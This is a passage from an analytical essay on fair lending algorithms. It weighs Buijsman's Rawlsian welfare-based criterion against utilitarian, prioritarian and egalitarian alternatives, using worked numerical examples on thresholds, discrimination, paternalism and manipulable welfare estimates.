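On this evidence, Buijsman's condition that a fairer model must not eventually bankrupt the lender would rarely rule out a modest change. The lower threshold in poorer areas cost about 0.6% of simulated profit, partly because those areas contained only about 18% of the people in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues' best models narrowed the gap between age groups at a cost of about 5% of profit. Full equality cost over 35% of profit in their data, and demographic parity cost 30% in Hardt and colleagues' older example.

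None of these figures includes the cost of running a bank, which makes a large difference. Suppose a lender earns €10 on every €100 it lends, after losses on bad loans, and spends €7 on staff, offices and its own borrowing, leaving a profit of €3. A 5% fall in the €10 costs it 50 cents, or a sixth of its profit. A 35% fall costs it €3.50, so it loses money.

The South African experiment is the best evidence that lending to rejected applicants can be profitable. A borrower who fully repaid a 1,000-rand loan paid 1,470 rand. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the extra loans in full, so the company would have received about 1,051 rand for every 1,000 it lent even if the other borrowers had paid nothing. Karlan and Zinman concluded that the extra loans were probably profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones.

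The high interest rate made this possible. At an annual rate of 36% on the original loan, borrowers would have owed 1,120 rand, and the lender would have needed 89% of them to repay to recover its money. A lender can therefore take on riskier borrowers and stay solvent by charging more, but a higher rate reduces what borrowers gain from a repaid loan and may cause more of them to default. The net effect on the group has to be calculated at the rate the lender would actually charge.

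Bankruptcy is also too extreme a test, because a lender losing money on a group of borrowers will probably raise its prices or stop serving them long before it fails. Either would hurt the people the policy was meant to help. Buijsman's reason for the condition is the group's long-term welfare, so the test should be whether the lender can afford to keep making these loans on similar terms. The South African experiment could not show this, because the company merged with a bank in 2005, before it could apply the results to its lending policy.

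## Whose welfare decides

A lender could know exactly how each model would affect every applicant and still have to decide whose gains and losses matter most. Buijsman gives priority to the disadvantaged group, based on Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society.

### The argument in four steps

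1. The difference principle applies to the decisions of individual companies as well as to society as a whole.
2. A disadvantaged group of applicants, such as Black mortgage applicants, can stand in for the least advantaged.
3. What matters is how well off that group is in absolute terms, whatever happens to the gap between it and other groups.
4. A lender should therefore accept a loss of accuracy if this leaves the group better off on balance, and otherwise keep the more accurate model.

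The last step is too weak when the lender has more than two models. In the earlier example with five bands of applicants, approving 20% of the disadvantaged group would raise its average credit score by 10.5 points, approving 40% would raise it by 16.5, and approving 50% would raise it by 12.75. The 50% option is better than the 20% option, but the difference principle calls for the greatest benefit, which comes from approving 40%. Buijsman also tells lenders in his summary to maximise the group's welfare, so choosing the 40% option applies his rule in full.

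### From a just society to a single bank

Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, its main political, legal and economic institutions. He warned against assuming that principles suited to this structure also suit the companies and associations within it. In his view, the principles for society limit how a bank may behave but do not determine which rules it should follow. For instance, a bank must respect people's basic rights, but Rawls does not say that it must choose its borrowers for the benefit of the least advantaged.

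Buijsman replies that companies help shape society, so society cannot become just if only governments follow the principles. He accepts practical limits and does not, for example, require a company to fix unequal schooling, although he would praise one that tried.

This reply implies that banks have some responsibility for the effects of their lending, but it doesn't follow that each bank should apply the difference principle to its own loans. Suppose a fairer model costs a bank €3 million a year in profit and brings poor applicants benefits worth €2 million. If the government could instead tax the bank €3 million and deliver €2.5 million to the same people, the tax would help them more. Buijsman's argument is therefore strongest where governments redistribute too little.

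But that is also where Rawls offers the least guidance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he asked which principles free and equal people would choose for a well-ordered democratic society. He assumed that nearly everyone in it would comply with them. Black applicants' lower savings and credit scores partly reflect past injustice, and philosophers disagree about whether we can also use principles for a just society to decide how to repair an unjust one.

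The first premise is easier to defend if a legislature makes the decision. A law that governs all lenders is much closer to the basic structure than one bank's choice of model. Such a law would also stop a bank that lends more generously from losing business to rivals that do not.

### Who counts as worst off

Buijsman acknowledges that Black mortgage applicants may not be exactly the same people as the worst-off. He thinks they are close enough because they are worse off than other applicants on average, and because focusing on society as a whole might hide groups that matter in a particular case.

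Being worse off than average is very different from being worst off, however. Many of the poorest people never apply for a mortgage. Buijsman also identifies the worst-off differently when he discusses an algorithm for diagnosing lung cancer. He asks whether they are the sickest patients or the people with the lowest socio-economic status, and chooses the second group because Rawls's principle is about people's overall position in society. By the same reasoning, the worst-off in lending would be poor applicants of every race.

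The choice of group can reverse the decision. Suppose 60 Black applicants have middle incomes and 40 have low incomes. A new model raises the total welfare of the middle-income applicants by 90 units and lowers that of the low-income applicants by 30. Black applicants gain 60 units as a group, but the poorest among them lose. Buijsman recommends monitoring people of low socio-economic status separately, which would reveal the conflict. He does not say which group should take priority, though his reading of Rawls suggests the poorest should.

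A lender can still have good reasons, independent of the difference principle, to check how its models treat Black applicants. The most obvious is to avoid racial discrimination, which is wrong whether or not its victims are poor.

It would not help to define the worst-off ever more narrowly, down to the single worst-off person. Chen and Hooker list several formulas for combining people's welfare, including one called maximin, which maximises the welfare of whoever has least. In the version of their mortgage model that treats a default as harmless, the benefit of a loan is its size multiplied by the chance of repayment. Suppose a lender has $12,000 to divide between two people, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 30% chance:

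| Rule | Loan to the safer applicant | Loan to the riskier applicant | Expected benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit | $12,000 | $0 | $10,800 and $0 |
| Highest product of the two benefits | $6,000 | $6,000 | $5,400 and $1,800 |
| Maximin | $3,000 | $9,000 | $2,700 and $2,700 |

Maximin gives the largest loan to the person least likely to repay it. Chen and Hooker say that rules that consider only fairness, such as maximin, might not suit mortgages because overall welfare matters so much there. Buijsman avoids the problem by looking at the average effect on a large group, but his answer depends on which people the group includes.

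### If equality of opportunity comes first

Rawls ranked equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle last. Fair equality of opportunity means that people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects whatever their social background. It applies to "offices and positions", and Buijsman gives hiring and education as the natural examples.

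In those areas he prefers parity measures to comparing welfare directly. He usually recommends conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect. He reasons that talent is spread equally across groups, so members of a group that gets fewer places probably had fewer opportunities. Ideally, he would test whether someone's social background caused the decision, but developers rarely have the reliable causal model this requires.

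He places lending under the difference principle. But he says that philosophers dispute the boundary and that organisations must partly decide for themselves which decisions are fundamental to taking part in society. He admits that healthcare could fall on either side, because illness limits the jobs people can do.

Credit could shape people's opportunities, as jobs and education do. A mortgage can give a family access to better schools, and a business loan can make someone an employer. In the South African experiment, the extra loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs. If loans should be treated like jobs and education, Buijsman's guidelines point to a parity measure. But demographic parity, one such measure, can raise a small group's approval rate so high that the group ends up worse off.

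Equality of opportunity may not require parity in lending. An applicant's risk of default depends heavily on income and savings, which differ between groups even if talent does not. Unlike a job, which pays a wage to someone who can do it, a loan that someone cannot repay leaves them poor and in debt. Better schools or help with a deposit would deal with the lack of opportunity more directly.

It is also uncertain whether Rawls's principle supports parity in hiring and education. The Blog of the APA's *John Rawls and Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2022) points out that Rawls does not say in his main book, *A Theory of Justice*, whether the principle requires or forbids preferential treatment. Taylor's *Rawlsian Affirmative Action* (2009) quotes the philosopher Samuel Freeman, who reports that Rawls said in lectures that preferential treatment was not part of fair equality of opportunity and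 might be incompatible with it. Freeman cautions that this does not mean Rawls always opposed preferential treatment. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* links demographic parity to a different theory, strict equality of outcomes.

Even where Buijsman favours parity, he wants organisations to check its effect on absolute welfare, since a parity rule that leaves disadvantaged people further behind has not given them more equal opportunities. This check is consistent with Rawls's ranking of opportunity above welfare if parity is only a rough sign of equal opportunity and not the goal itself. A bank that followed this advice would compare net effects whichever principle it started from.

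### Should lenders watch the false positive rate?

Buijsman also advises lenders to focus on the fairness measure with the biggest effect on people's welfare. In lending, he thinks this is the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves. He suggests starting with a measure that keeps false positives low, and says this explains why people tend to favour predictive equality.

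A lending model can have equal error rates across groups and still harm one group much more than another. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 20 would default in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that approves half of the would-be defaulters in each group satisfies predictive equality, but it leads to 10 defaults in the first group and 25 in the second.

A low false positive rate is no better as a target, since a lender can reduce it to zero by denying everyone. Buijsman also makes this point and says that minimising false positives may not give the best overall result. A model with a lower rate can be worse for the group even when the lender still approves some applicants. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, one model approved 5% of would-be defaulters and the other 35%, yet the second was better for the group at a harm ratio of 1/2.

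He also moves too quickly from the harm of one mistake to the harm of all of them. The more cautious of those two models wrongly approved 20 applicants and wrongly rejected 220. Even if each default hurts twice as much as a repaid loan helps, the group loses 40 units of welfare from the wrongful approvals and 220 from the wrongful rejections, so a lender that tracked only wrongful approvals would overlook the larger loss.

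The false positive rate is also hard to measure because of selective labels: a lender doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Measuring the net effect of the model a lender already uses requires only the outcomes of the loans it made. The false positive rate could serve as a warning where good estimates exist, but Buijsman's own principle gives no reason to equalise it across groups.

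### Four theories and three models

The most contested premise is that only the absolute welfare of the worst-off counts, because other theories of justice reject it. An example with three models shows how the theories differ. The numbers are units of welfare for two groups of equal size.

| | Disadvantaged group | Other group | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 370 | 800 | 1,170 | 430 |
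| Model B | 390 | 760 | 1,150 | 370 |
| Model C | 360 | 400 | 760 | 40 |

A utilitarian chooses A because it has the highest total welfare. Someone who applies the difference principle chooses B because the disadvantaged group is better off under it than under A or C. A strict egalitarian, who cares only about the size of the gap between the groups, chooses C because its gap is the smallest.

A prioritarian thinks that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple way to express this is to multiply the disadvantaged group's welfare by a weight w. Moving from A to B gives that group 20 units and takes 40 from the other, so B is better when

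20 × w > 40, or w > 2.

A prioritarian would agree with the utilitarian at a weight of 1.5 and with Buijsman at a weight of 3. Proportional fairness, another formula on Chen and Hooker's list, selects the model with the highest product of the groups' welfare. It also selects B, but narrowly, by 296,400 to 296,000.

The difference principle and the prioritarian view can favor different models when a small gain for the worse-off comes with a large loss for others. Suppose a fourth model gave the disadvantaged group 391 units and the other group 500. Under the difference principle, this model beats B because the disadvantaged group has one more unit, and the 260 units that the other group loses don't count. A prioritarian would agree only if they gave a unit for the disadvantaged group more than 260 times the weight of a unit for the other group. Loi and Christen (2021), in *Choosing how to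 discriminate*, describe a similar case in insurance. A country bans prices based on risk, so premiums double for almost everyone, while the least fit customers, many of them poor, save 10%. Loi and Christen think a prioritarian would oppose the ban because the poor gain so little from it.

Buijsman's rule has a serious weakness as a guide for a bank. It requires the lender to stay solvent, which protects the bank from ruinous policies, but it does not protect other applicants from large losses in return for trivial gains. A high but finite priority weight would prevent this while keeping most of what is attractive about his view.

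### The levelling-down objection

Model C is worse for both groups than either of the other models. A lender that switched from A to C would take 10 units from the disadvantaged group and 400 from the other group to shrink the gap. Philosophers call this levelling down. They object that if equality is valuable in itself, C must be better than A in at least one respect, even though it is better for nobody. Lenders can face such choices in practice, since Hu and Chen found that tightening a fairness rule sometimes reduced approvals in both groups.

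Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. Loi and Christen name Gerald Cohen and Larry Temkin as examples. Such an egalitarian can say that C is fairer than A but worse overall, because the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in fairness.

How much can someone care about the gap without choosing C? Suppose they subtract k units from the total for every unit of the gap. They then choose A if k is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and about 1.18, and C if it is higher. For two groups, the same score is

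(1 + k) × disadvantaged group's welfare + (1 − k) × other group's welfare.

If k is above 1, the better-off group's welfare counts against a model, so making that group worse off counts as an improvement in itself. An egalitarian with k below 1 never prefers a model that is worse for both groups. As long as the same group remains worse off, this egalitarian also makes the same choices as a prioritarian who gives that group's welfare a weight of (1 + k)/(1 − k). At k = 1/3 this weight is 2, the point at which the prioritarian switched from A to B. Moderate egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about why B is better, but a lender can often satisfy both with the same model.

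Egalitarians can also argue that a large gap harms the people at the bottom. If one group can borrow far more, its members may outbid the other group for houses. Loi and Christen claim that unequal access to insurance leaves nobody worse off, but they acknowledge that this assumes there is no envy or competition of this kind. If the 370 units in Model A already include the effect of higher house prices, the argument doesn't change the comparison. If they include only the direct effects of the loans, the disadvantaged group might be better off under C, and choosing C would then not be levelling down.

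### Scoring the theories

Loi and Christen doubt that philosophers will settle these disagreements, so they suggest ways to choose an algorithm without settling them. They write about private insurance, where more accurate predictions often mean higher premiums for disadvantaged people.

Their first method uses six moral principles. Three concern the results, namely utilitarianism, prioritarianism and egalitarianism. Under the others, people should not pay more because of traits they did not choose, because of what other people choose to do, or because of statistical differences that an injustice has created. The insurer states how confident it is in each principle, scores each algorithm on each one, and adds up the scores weighted by confidence. In their example, the algorithms differ in how much they raise prices for one sex:

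| Principle | Confidence | Most accurate algorithm | Compromise algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchosen traits | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| Other people's choices | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unjust statistical differences | 0.7 | −100 | −50 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.3 | 100 | 80 |
| Prioritarianism | 0.5 | 30 | 90 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.2 | −30 | −10 |
| Weighted total | | −81 | 7 |

A third algorithm avoids discrimination completely but is so inaccurate that the insurer could not stay in business. It scores 0 on everything, because its effect is the same as having no insurance. The compromise has the highest total, with 7 points.

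Buijsman objects that there are no clear guidelines for setting the scores or the weights. He adds that choosing between abstract moral principles may be harder than deciding which kind of mistake is worse in a particular case. The example supports him. If the insurer's confidence in the principle about unjust differences rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the compromise would score −0.5 and the insurer should offer no insurance, yet few people could say with assurance which of those two confidence levels matches their own.

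Loi and Christen call their proposal modest and warn readers not to take the numbers as precise. Buijsman's alternative of working from a single theory does not remove the uncertainty, because it has the same effect as giving that theory full confidence and the others none. He accepts that other theories would lead to different choices, and encourages philosophers to work out those theories in the same detail.

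The second method is to choose an algorithm that people with different theories could all accept. An insurer should replace its current algorithm only if the new one produces more total welfare, improves the position of the worst-off, reduces inequality and can survive in the market. This avoids weights, but it favours the algorithm the company already uses, so two lenders with the same options would keep different models if they started with different ones. A lender that uses Model A could not switch to B because total welfare would fall, and a lender that uses B could not switch to A because the disadvantaged group would lose.

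### Giving each group a weight

Economists usually handle such disagreements by stating how much each group's welfare counts. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) imagine a planner who can accept a limited number of people. The planner multiplies each person's expected outcome by a weight for their group, then accepts the people with the highest weighted outcomes. In the paper's lending example, the outcome is repayment, and the planner gives minority borrowers more weight.

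Suppose the planner gives a weight of 1.2 to the disadvantaged group and 1 to everyone else. If the last person accepted from the other group has a 72% chance of repaying, the planner accepts people from the disadvantaged group who have at least a 60% chance, since 1.2 × 60% is 72%. Rambachan and colleagues proved that the weights change only these thresholds. The planner still wants the most accurate predictions and has no reason to hide applicants' race from the model or train it under a fairness constraint. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), and found in college admissions data that including race could improve both fairness and efficiency. American law generally bars lenders from including race in their models.

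Liang and Lu (2024) show that choosing a model by welfare can fundamentally conflict with choosing one under a fairness constraint. For example, a rule that limited the gap to 50 units would force the lender to choose Model C, even though no positive weights on the two groups' welfare could make it the best of the three models.

Weights need justifying as much as Loi and Christen's scores do, but they are easier to discuss. A weight of 2 means whoever sets it would take up to two units from the better-off group to give one unit to the worse-off group. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that organisations using this approach have to defend their thresholds openly and cannot simply call an algorithm fair by design. He also says the approach improves accuracy by 5% to 30% compared with fairness constraints, but cites no study for that range.

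The result depends as much on which outcome is counted as on the weight. If the outcome is repayment, a default leaves the total unchanged, so a weight of 10 would lower the threshold in the example from 60% to about 7%. If the outcome is the borrower's own welfare, anyone whose chance of repaying is below break-even loses on average, and no weight can turn that loss into a gain. Rambachan and colleagues assume that society agrees on the outcome and leave open what to do when it does not. As an example of what can go wrong, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted their medical costs instead of their health, which led to large racial disparities in who got extra care.

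Weights can also balance borrowers against the lender. Suppose a lender and a borrower each gain 1 from a repaid loan, while a default costs the lender 4.6 and the borrower 2. If the borrower's welfare counts w times as much as the lender's profit, a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is above (4.6 + 2w) / (5.6 + 3w):

| Weight on the borrower | Lowest chance of repayment worth approving |
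|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 71% |
| Extremely large | 67% |

A lender that cares only about profit would set the threshold at 82%. Buijsman's rule puts all the weight on the borrower and lowers the threshold to 67%, unless the lender would run out of money first. Someone who thinks borrowers matter more than profits, but not infinitely more, would choose a threshold between the two.

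## Objections to choosing by welfare

A lender can adjust the weights in its calculation to fit almost any view about whose welfare matters most, but changing the weights doesn't help if the lender wrongs applicants in a way unrelated to their welfare. Choosing by net effect could also harm some borrowers to benefit others, override what applicants want, or let lenders manipulate the figures.

### Discrimination that spares its victims a loss

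Choosing a lending policy only by its effect on Black applicants' welfare can favour a policy that most people would call racial discrimination. Suppose a lender approves white applicants with at least a 75% chance of repaying but requires 85% from Black applicants. The higher threshold excludes 100 Black applicants who each have an 80% chance. If a default hurts a borrower nine times as much as a repaid loan helps, lending to these applicants would have an expected net effect of 80 − 9 × 20 = −100. Black applicants as a group are therefore better off under the higher threshold than under a common threshold of 75%.

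The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition on which an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. In one example, an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. He has discriminated against her even though she then finds a better-paid job. One explanation is that losing the first job was a local disadvantage, even though she ended up better off overall. An applicant whom a lender rejects because of her race likewise suffers a local disadvantage in losing the loan, even if the loan would have ruined her financially.

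Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, names three main accounts, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. A measure of welfare captures much of the wrong on the first account, but on the other two a lender could wrong people without making them worse off. Knight, in *The Injustice of Discrimination*, argues that every account he considers fails to cover some unjust cases, and finds combining two of them promising. On this combined view, both absolute disadvantage and disadvantage compared with others can make discrimination unjust, but the net effect on welfare covers only absolute disadvantage.

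The opposing view is consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes matter morally. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) write that a rule against using race limits which policies a lender may choose, regardless of the outcomes. They note that the particular limits in such theories are hard to justify, and that following them sometimes means choosing a policy with worse results. They do not claim that consequentialism settles the question.

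*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example in which ignoring sex does harm. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied the same cutoff to everyone would detain some women while releasing men who were more dangerous. A tool that took sex into account could protect the public equally well and detain fewer people. But a man detained under it could complain that a woman with the same record would have gone free, so a strict ban on using sex would protect him but harm women who would otherwise be released.

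Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat equally risky people alike. This would rule out the lender's separate thresholds of 75% and 85%. It would also rule out the subtler trick of judging applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. A bank that did this could estimate risk correctly on average for every neighbourhood, yet it would turn away creditworthy people who live in risky ones.

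Equal rates are a poor test of discrimination too. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) studied a hospital programme for patients with complex needs that had room for about 1,000 people. They compared enrolling the patients most likely to have high medical costs with a rule that missed the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group:

| | Highest predicted costs | Equal share missed |
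|---|---|---|
| Enrolled patients who had high costs | 758 | 747 |
| Black patients enrolled | 205 | 113 |

The first method missed a smaller share of high-cost patients among Black patients than among white patients. Equalising these shares meant raising the threshold for Black patients, which reduced their places by 45%. Among women aged 25 to 34, the first method missed a larger share of Black high-cost patients, so equalising the shares gave Black patients more places.

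Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that designers should weigh the consequences of each policy directly. Their figures also show how difficult this is, because a place in the programme does not necessarily improve a patient's health. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs, but the number of chronic conditions a patient had was almost unrelated to how much the programme would probably help.

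None of this makes the 85% threshold acceptable. The best reply combines the two views. A lender can first exclude any model that treats applicants worse because of their race, then choose the remaining model with the highest net effect. In the opening example, it would ideally raise the threshold to 90% for everyone, since below that level the loans harm white borrowers too. If 75% is the only common threshold the lender will accept, respecting the constraint leaves Black applicants worse off by 100 units of welfare. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong whatever its effects has to accept that loss. Even Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow for such concerns, because they would also judge a pretrial decision tool by how well it respects due process.

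The constraint against discrimination must be fairly narrow to be usable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which discrimination requires that a trait, such as race, be among the person's reasons for acting. On another view, the trait only has to explain the disadvantage, so neutral rules with a disparate impact can count as discrimination. Banning every such rule would exclude almost any accurate lending model, because income and savings differ between groups. But a ban on deliberately disadvantaging people because of their race would still let lenders choose between most models by their net effect on welfare.

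### Who pays for the extra loans

A group can gain from a model that harms many of its members. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, Model B made 200 more loans than Model A, of which 80 were repaid. At a harm ratio of 1/2, these loans raised the group's welfare by 20 units. But suppose the 200 people consist of two kinds of applicant:

| Extra borrowers | Chance of repaying | Repaid | Defaults | Net effect |
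|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | +40 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 | −20 |

Model B is still better for the group, but the second hundred would be better off on average without loans. Card and Smith note more generally that very different distributions of welfare can have the same total.

If the lender can tell the two kinds apart, choosing by net effect does not require this sacrifice, because the lender would approve only the first hundred and gain 40 units instead of 20. The problem arises when the lender only compares two ready-made models, or when a parity rule requires a certain number of approvals.

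That still leaves the 40 people in the first hundred who default. Their loans were good bets, but they lost. One way to take their losses more seriously is to count a dollar as worth more to someone who has less. Card and Smith mention a logarithmic scale, on which losing half your money is equally bad whether you have $10,000 or $100,000. Suppose a repaid loan leaves someone $2,000 better off and a default leaves them $4,000 worse off. The harm ratio is 2 in dollars, but on the logarithmic scale it depends on the borrower's wealth:

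| Borrower's wealth | Harm ratio | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.1 | 68% |
| $10,000 | 2.8 | 74% |
| $5,000 | 4.8 | 83% |

A loan with a 75% chance of repayment is therefore worth having for the first two borrowers but not for the third. A lender that used the same dollar figure for everyone would approve too many of the people who can least afford a loss. The scale can also account for risk aversion. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a risk-averse person may prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with a better average.

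Borrowers have asked for the loan and can turn it down, so they have less to complain about than people who are harmed without any say, such as conscripts. Rejected applicants, however, have no such choice. Model A denies loans to 80 people who would have repaid so that 120 others avoid a default. A critic who objects to harming some people to benefit others should therefore object to Model A as well.

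Consent is a good answer only when people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Most of the digital borrowers in Malawi did not know the terms of their loans. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey's warning that people should bear the consequences of their choices only if they chose under equal conditions. Someone who borrows to avoid eviction has much less freedom to refuse than someone who borrows for a holiday.

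A borrower's consent also doesn't cover other people harmed by a default. The borrower's children may lose their home, and a foreclosure can lower the value of neighbouring houses. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that most of the gains and losses from lending stay within the borrower's community, so the policy that is best overall is also best for each community. This helps with complaints by one community against another, but within a community, the neighbour whose house loses value may not be the person who benefits from the loan.

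### When a lender may use a lottery

A lender that approves some applicants at random to learn who repays makes the element of chance explicit. This is not in itself discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an employer who flips a coin to decide whom to hire from one who holds a trait against an applicant. The danger is to the applicants approved at random. Card and Smith warn that a loan could severely harm someone who cannot afford it.

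They contrast such experiments with clinical trials. Doctors agree that the aim is to save lives and reduce suffering, can reasonably expect a result to hold for other patients, and follow established rules that protect participants. Lenders have no comparable agreement about what a loan should achieve, and a result from one year may not hold after interest rates or house prices change.

Each participant in a lending lottery should therefore have a chance of repaying that is above their own break-even chance, as far as anyone can tell, and should know the risk. A good average for the group is not enough to justify the lottery. At the repayment rate in the South African experiment, a loan is a reasonable bet for the borrower if the harm ratio is 2 but a bad one if it is 5, however much the lender learns. The experiment protected the people most likely to default by leaving out applicants whom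 loan officers had firmly rejected. A lender can reduce the remaining harm by making the experimental loans small and charging no late fees.

### Refusing a loan for the applicant's own good

Choosing the more cautious model to protect borrowers means turning down people who want to borrow. Card and Smith report the criticism that an impartial view of other people's welfare can be subtly paternalist, and point to a long history of philosophers who presumed to know what was best for others. Paternalism can also be discriminatory, as when a law bans women from dangerous jobs for their own safety.

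Most refusals protect the lender's own money, so they are not paternalistic. A refusal needs a paternalist reason only if the loan would be profitable for the lender but bad for the borrower on average. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study would make no such loans at a harm ratio of 2 but would make some at a ratio of 9.

High interest rates make it more common for a loan to cover its principal but leave the borrower worse off. At the rates the South African company charged, a lender could recover its money if 68% of borrowers repaid and the rest paid nothing. If those borrowers had a harm ratio of 5, every loan with a chance of repayment between 68% and 83% would, on average, cover its principal but leave the borrower worse off.

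Whether a lender should refuse such a loan depends on what the lender and the applicant each know. The lender usually has the better estimate of the chance of repayment, because it has seen many similar loans, but the applicant usually knows better what the money is for. Suppose the harm ratio is 2 for most borrowers, but one applicant needs a car to keep her job and would gain three times as much as most borrowers. Her harm ratio is 2/3, so she breaks even at a 40% chance of repaying. If the lender puts her chance at 60% and refuses her for her own good, it makes her worse off on average by its own measure.

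Suppose another applicant thinks he has a 95% chance of repaying, but the lender's well-tested model puts it at 50%. He doesn't know he faces a 50% risk of default, so he hasn't accepted it. The lender should tell him. If he still wants the loan because of what he would gain from it, the case for refusing is much weaker. If he insists only because he thinks the model must be wrong about him, his insistence carries less weight, since the lender has better evidence about his chance of repaying.

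Affordability laws can restrict lending even to borrowers who understand the risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires American mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower can repay. South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 treats a loan as reckless if the lender goes ahead despite information that the borrower doesn't understand its risks and costs. The loan is also reckless if the information shows that the borrower would become over-indebted, whether or not they understand those risks.

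Paternalism is only one reason for these laws. A lender that profits from a harmful loan has an incentive to describe every borrower as well informed, and a court would struggle to check what each borrower understood. Reckless lending also hurts people outside the contract. Card and Smith cite the American subprime mortgage crisis as an example of the damage lending policies can do when they ignore wider effects.

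The net effect, as measured in this report, also ignores how borrowers manage to repay. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires lenders to consider whether a customer can repay without borrowing more, missing other bills or suffering a significant adverse effect on their finances. Someone who repays every instalment by falling behind on the rent fails this test, yet the formula counts the loan as a correct approval. A lender that wants to measure welfare should record such loans separately, for instance by asking a sample of borrowers how they found the money.

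An affordability rule also ignores how much the applicant would gain. It might stop the woman who needs a car from getting a loan that is worth the risk for her. But it would probably protect the hundred applicants with a 20% chance of repaying, whom a lender might otherwise sacrifice for a favourable group total. A lender can treat affordability as a minimum standard for each loan and use the net effect to choose among the models that meet it. This would disadvantage well-informed applicants with unusual needs, so a lender should let them explain those needs to a person who can reconsider the decision where the law permits.

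### Estimates that suit the lender

Buijsman accepts that a lender often does not know how an algorithm affects people's welfare, especially in the long run. He adds that no single measure of welfare suits every decision, and that the choice of measure depends on people's values. He still thinks lenders should act on their best estimate, because welfare is the right thing to estimate. Until better measures exist, he suggests looking at the goods an algorithm distributes, such as loans or health. For lending, this fallback is risky unless the lender counts good and bad loans separately.

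Card and Smith go further and call it a political act to advocate one measure of value as correct. A company that makes this choice alone can choose whatever suits it. For example, it can decide how many years of harm to count. Suppose a repaid loan brings an immediate gain of 1, and a default costs 0.5 in the first year and in each of the next five. Card and Smith describe a discount factor, which sets how much each year counts relative to the year before. Model B is better for the group when the harm ratio is below 2/3, so the factor can decide the result:

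| Discount factor | Harm ratio | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all years count equally) | 3.0 | A |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | A |
| 0 (only the first year counts) | 0.5 | B |

A lender that preferred Model B could follow its borrowers for one year, report the harm it found and leave out the other five years. Parity measures have the same limitation because, as Card and Smith point out, they cover only immediate consequences.

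The lender could also adjust its forecast of repayment. At a harm ratio of 1, Model B is better if more than half of the 200 extra borrowers repay. The true number is 80, so a forecast of 101 would reverse the decision, and people could easily mistake such a modest error for optimism.

Outsiders can check a lender's approval rates more easily than its estimate of the net effect on welfare, so the lender should publish both. A regulator can then see when the approval rate rises but the estimated net effect falls, and ask the lender why.

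The lender should also not choose the harm ratio alone. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) propose asking stakeholders which outcomes they prefer before a computer searches for the best policy. Their main example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California. With a budget of $50,000 a year, maximising attendance would mean spending an average of $6.86 on each white client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client, who tend to live further from the court. Equal spending would mean fewer rides and more missed court dates. The researchers therefore surveyed people about how many court appearances they would give up for more equal spending.

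The 2022 version of their paper applies the idea to lenders that want to be repaid but also want similar lending rates across neighbourhoods. A regulator could set the harm ratio the same way, by asking borrowers, including some who have defaulted, how bad a default is compared with the benefit of a repaid loan, though people will still disagree about whom to ask. The regulator should set the ratio before anyone sees the models' results, so that nobody can choose it to favour a particular model.

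The lender can make its choice easier to dispute by publishing the ratio at which the decision would change, which is 2/3 for Models A and B. A reader who thinks a default is twice as bad as a repaid loan is good can then see that Model A is better, whatever ratio the lender used.

Readers would still have to trust the forecast of 80 extra repaid loans and 120 extra defaults behind that ratio. If the lender adopts Model B, the forecast can eventually be checked against actual repayments. If it keeps Model A, the 200 applicants get no loans, so nobody can observe whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem). A lender that exaggerates defaults to justify rejecting applicants is therefore much harder to catch than one that exaggerates repayment to justify lending to them. A regulator could make exaggerated defaults easier to detect by requiring an independent trial that lends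 to a small random sample of the rejected applicants, limited to those who know the risk and probably stand to gain.
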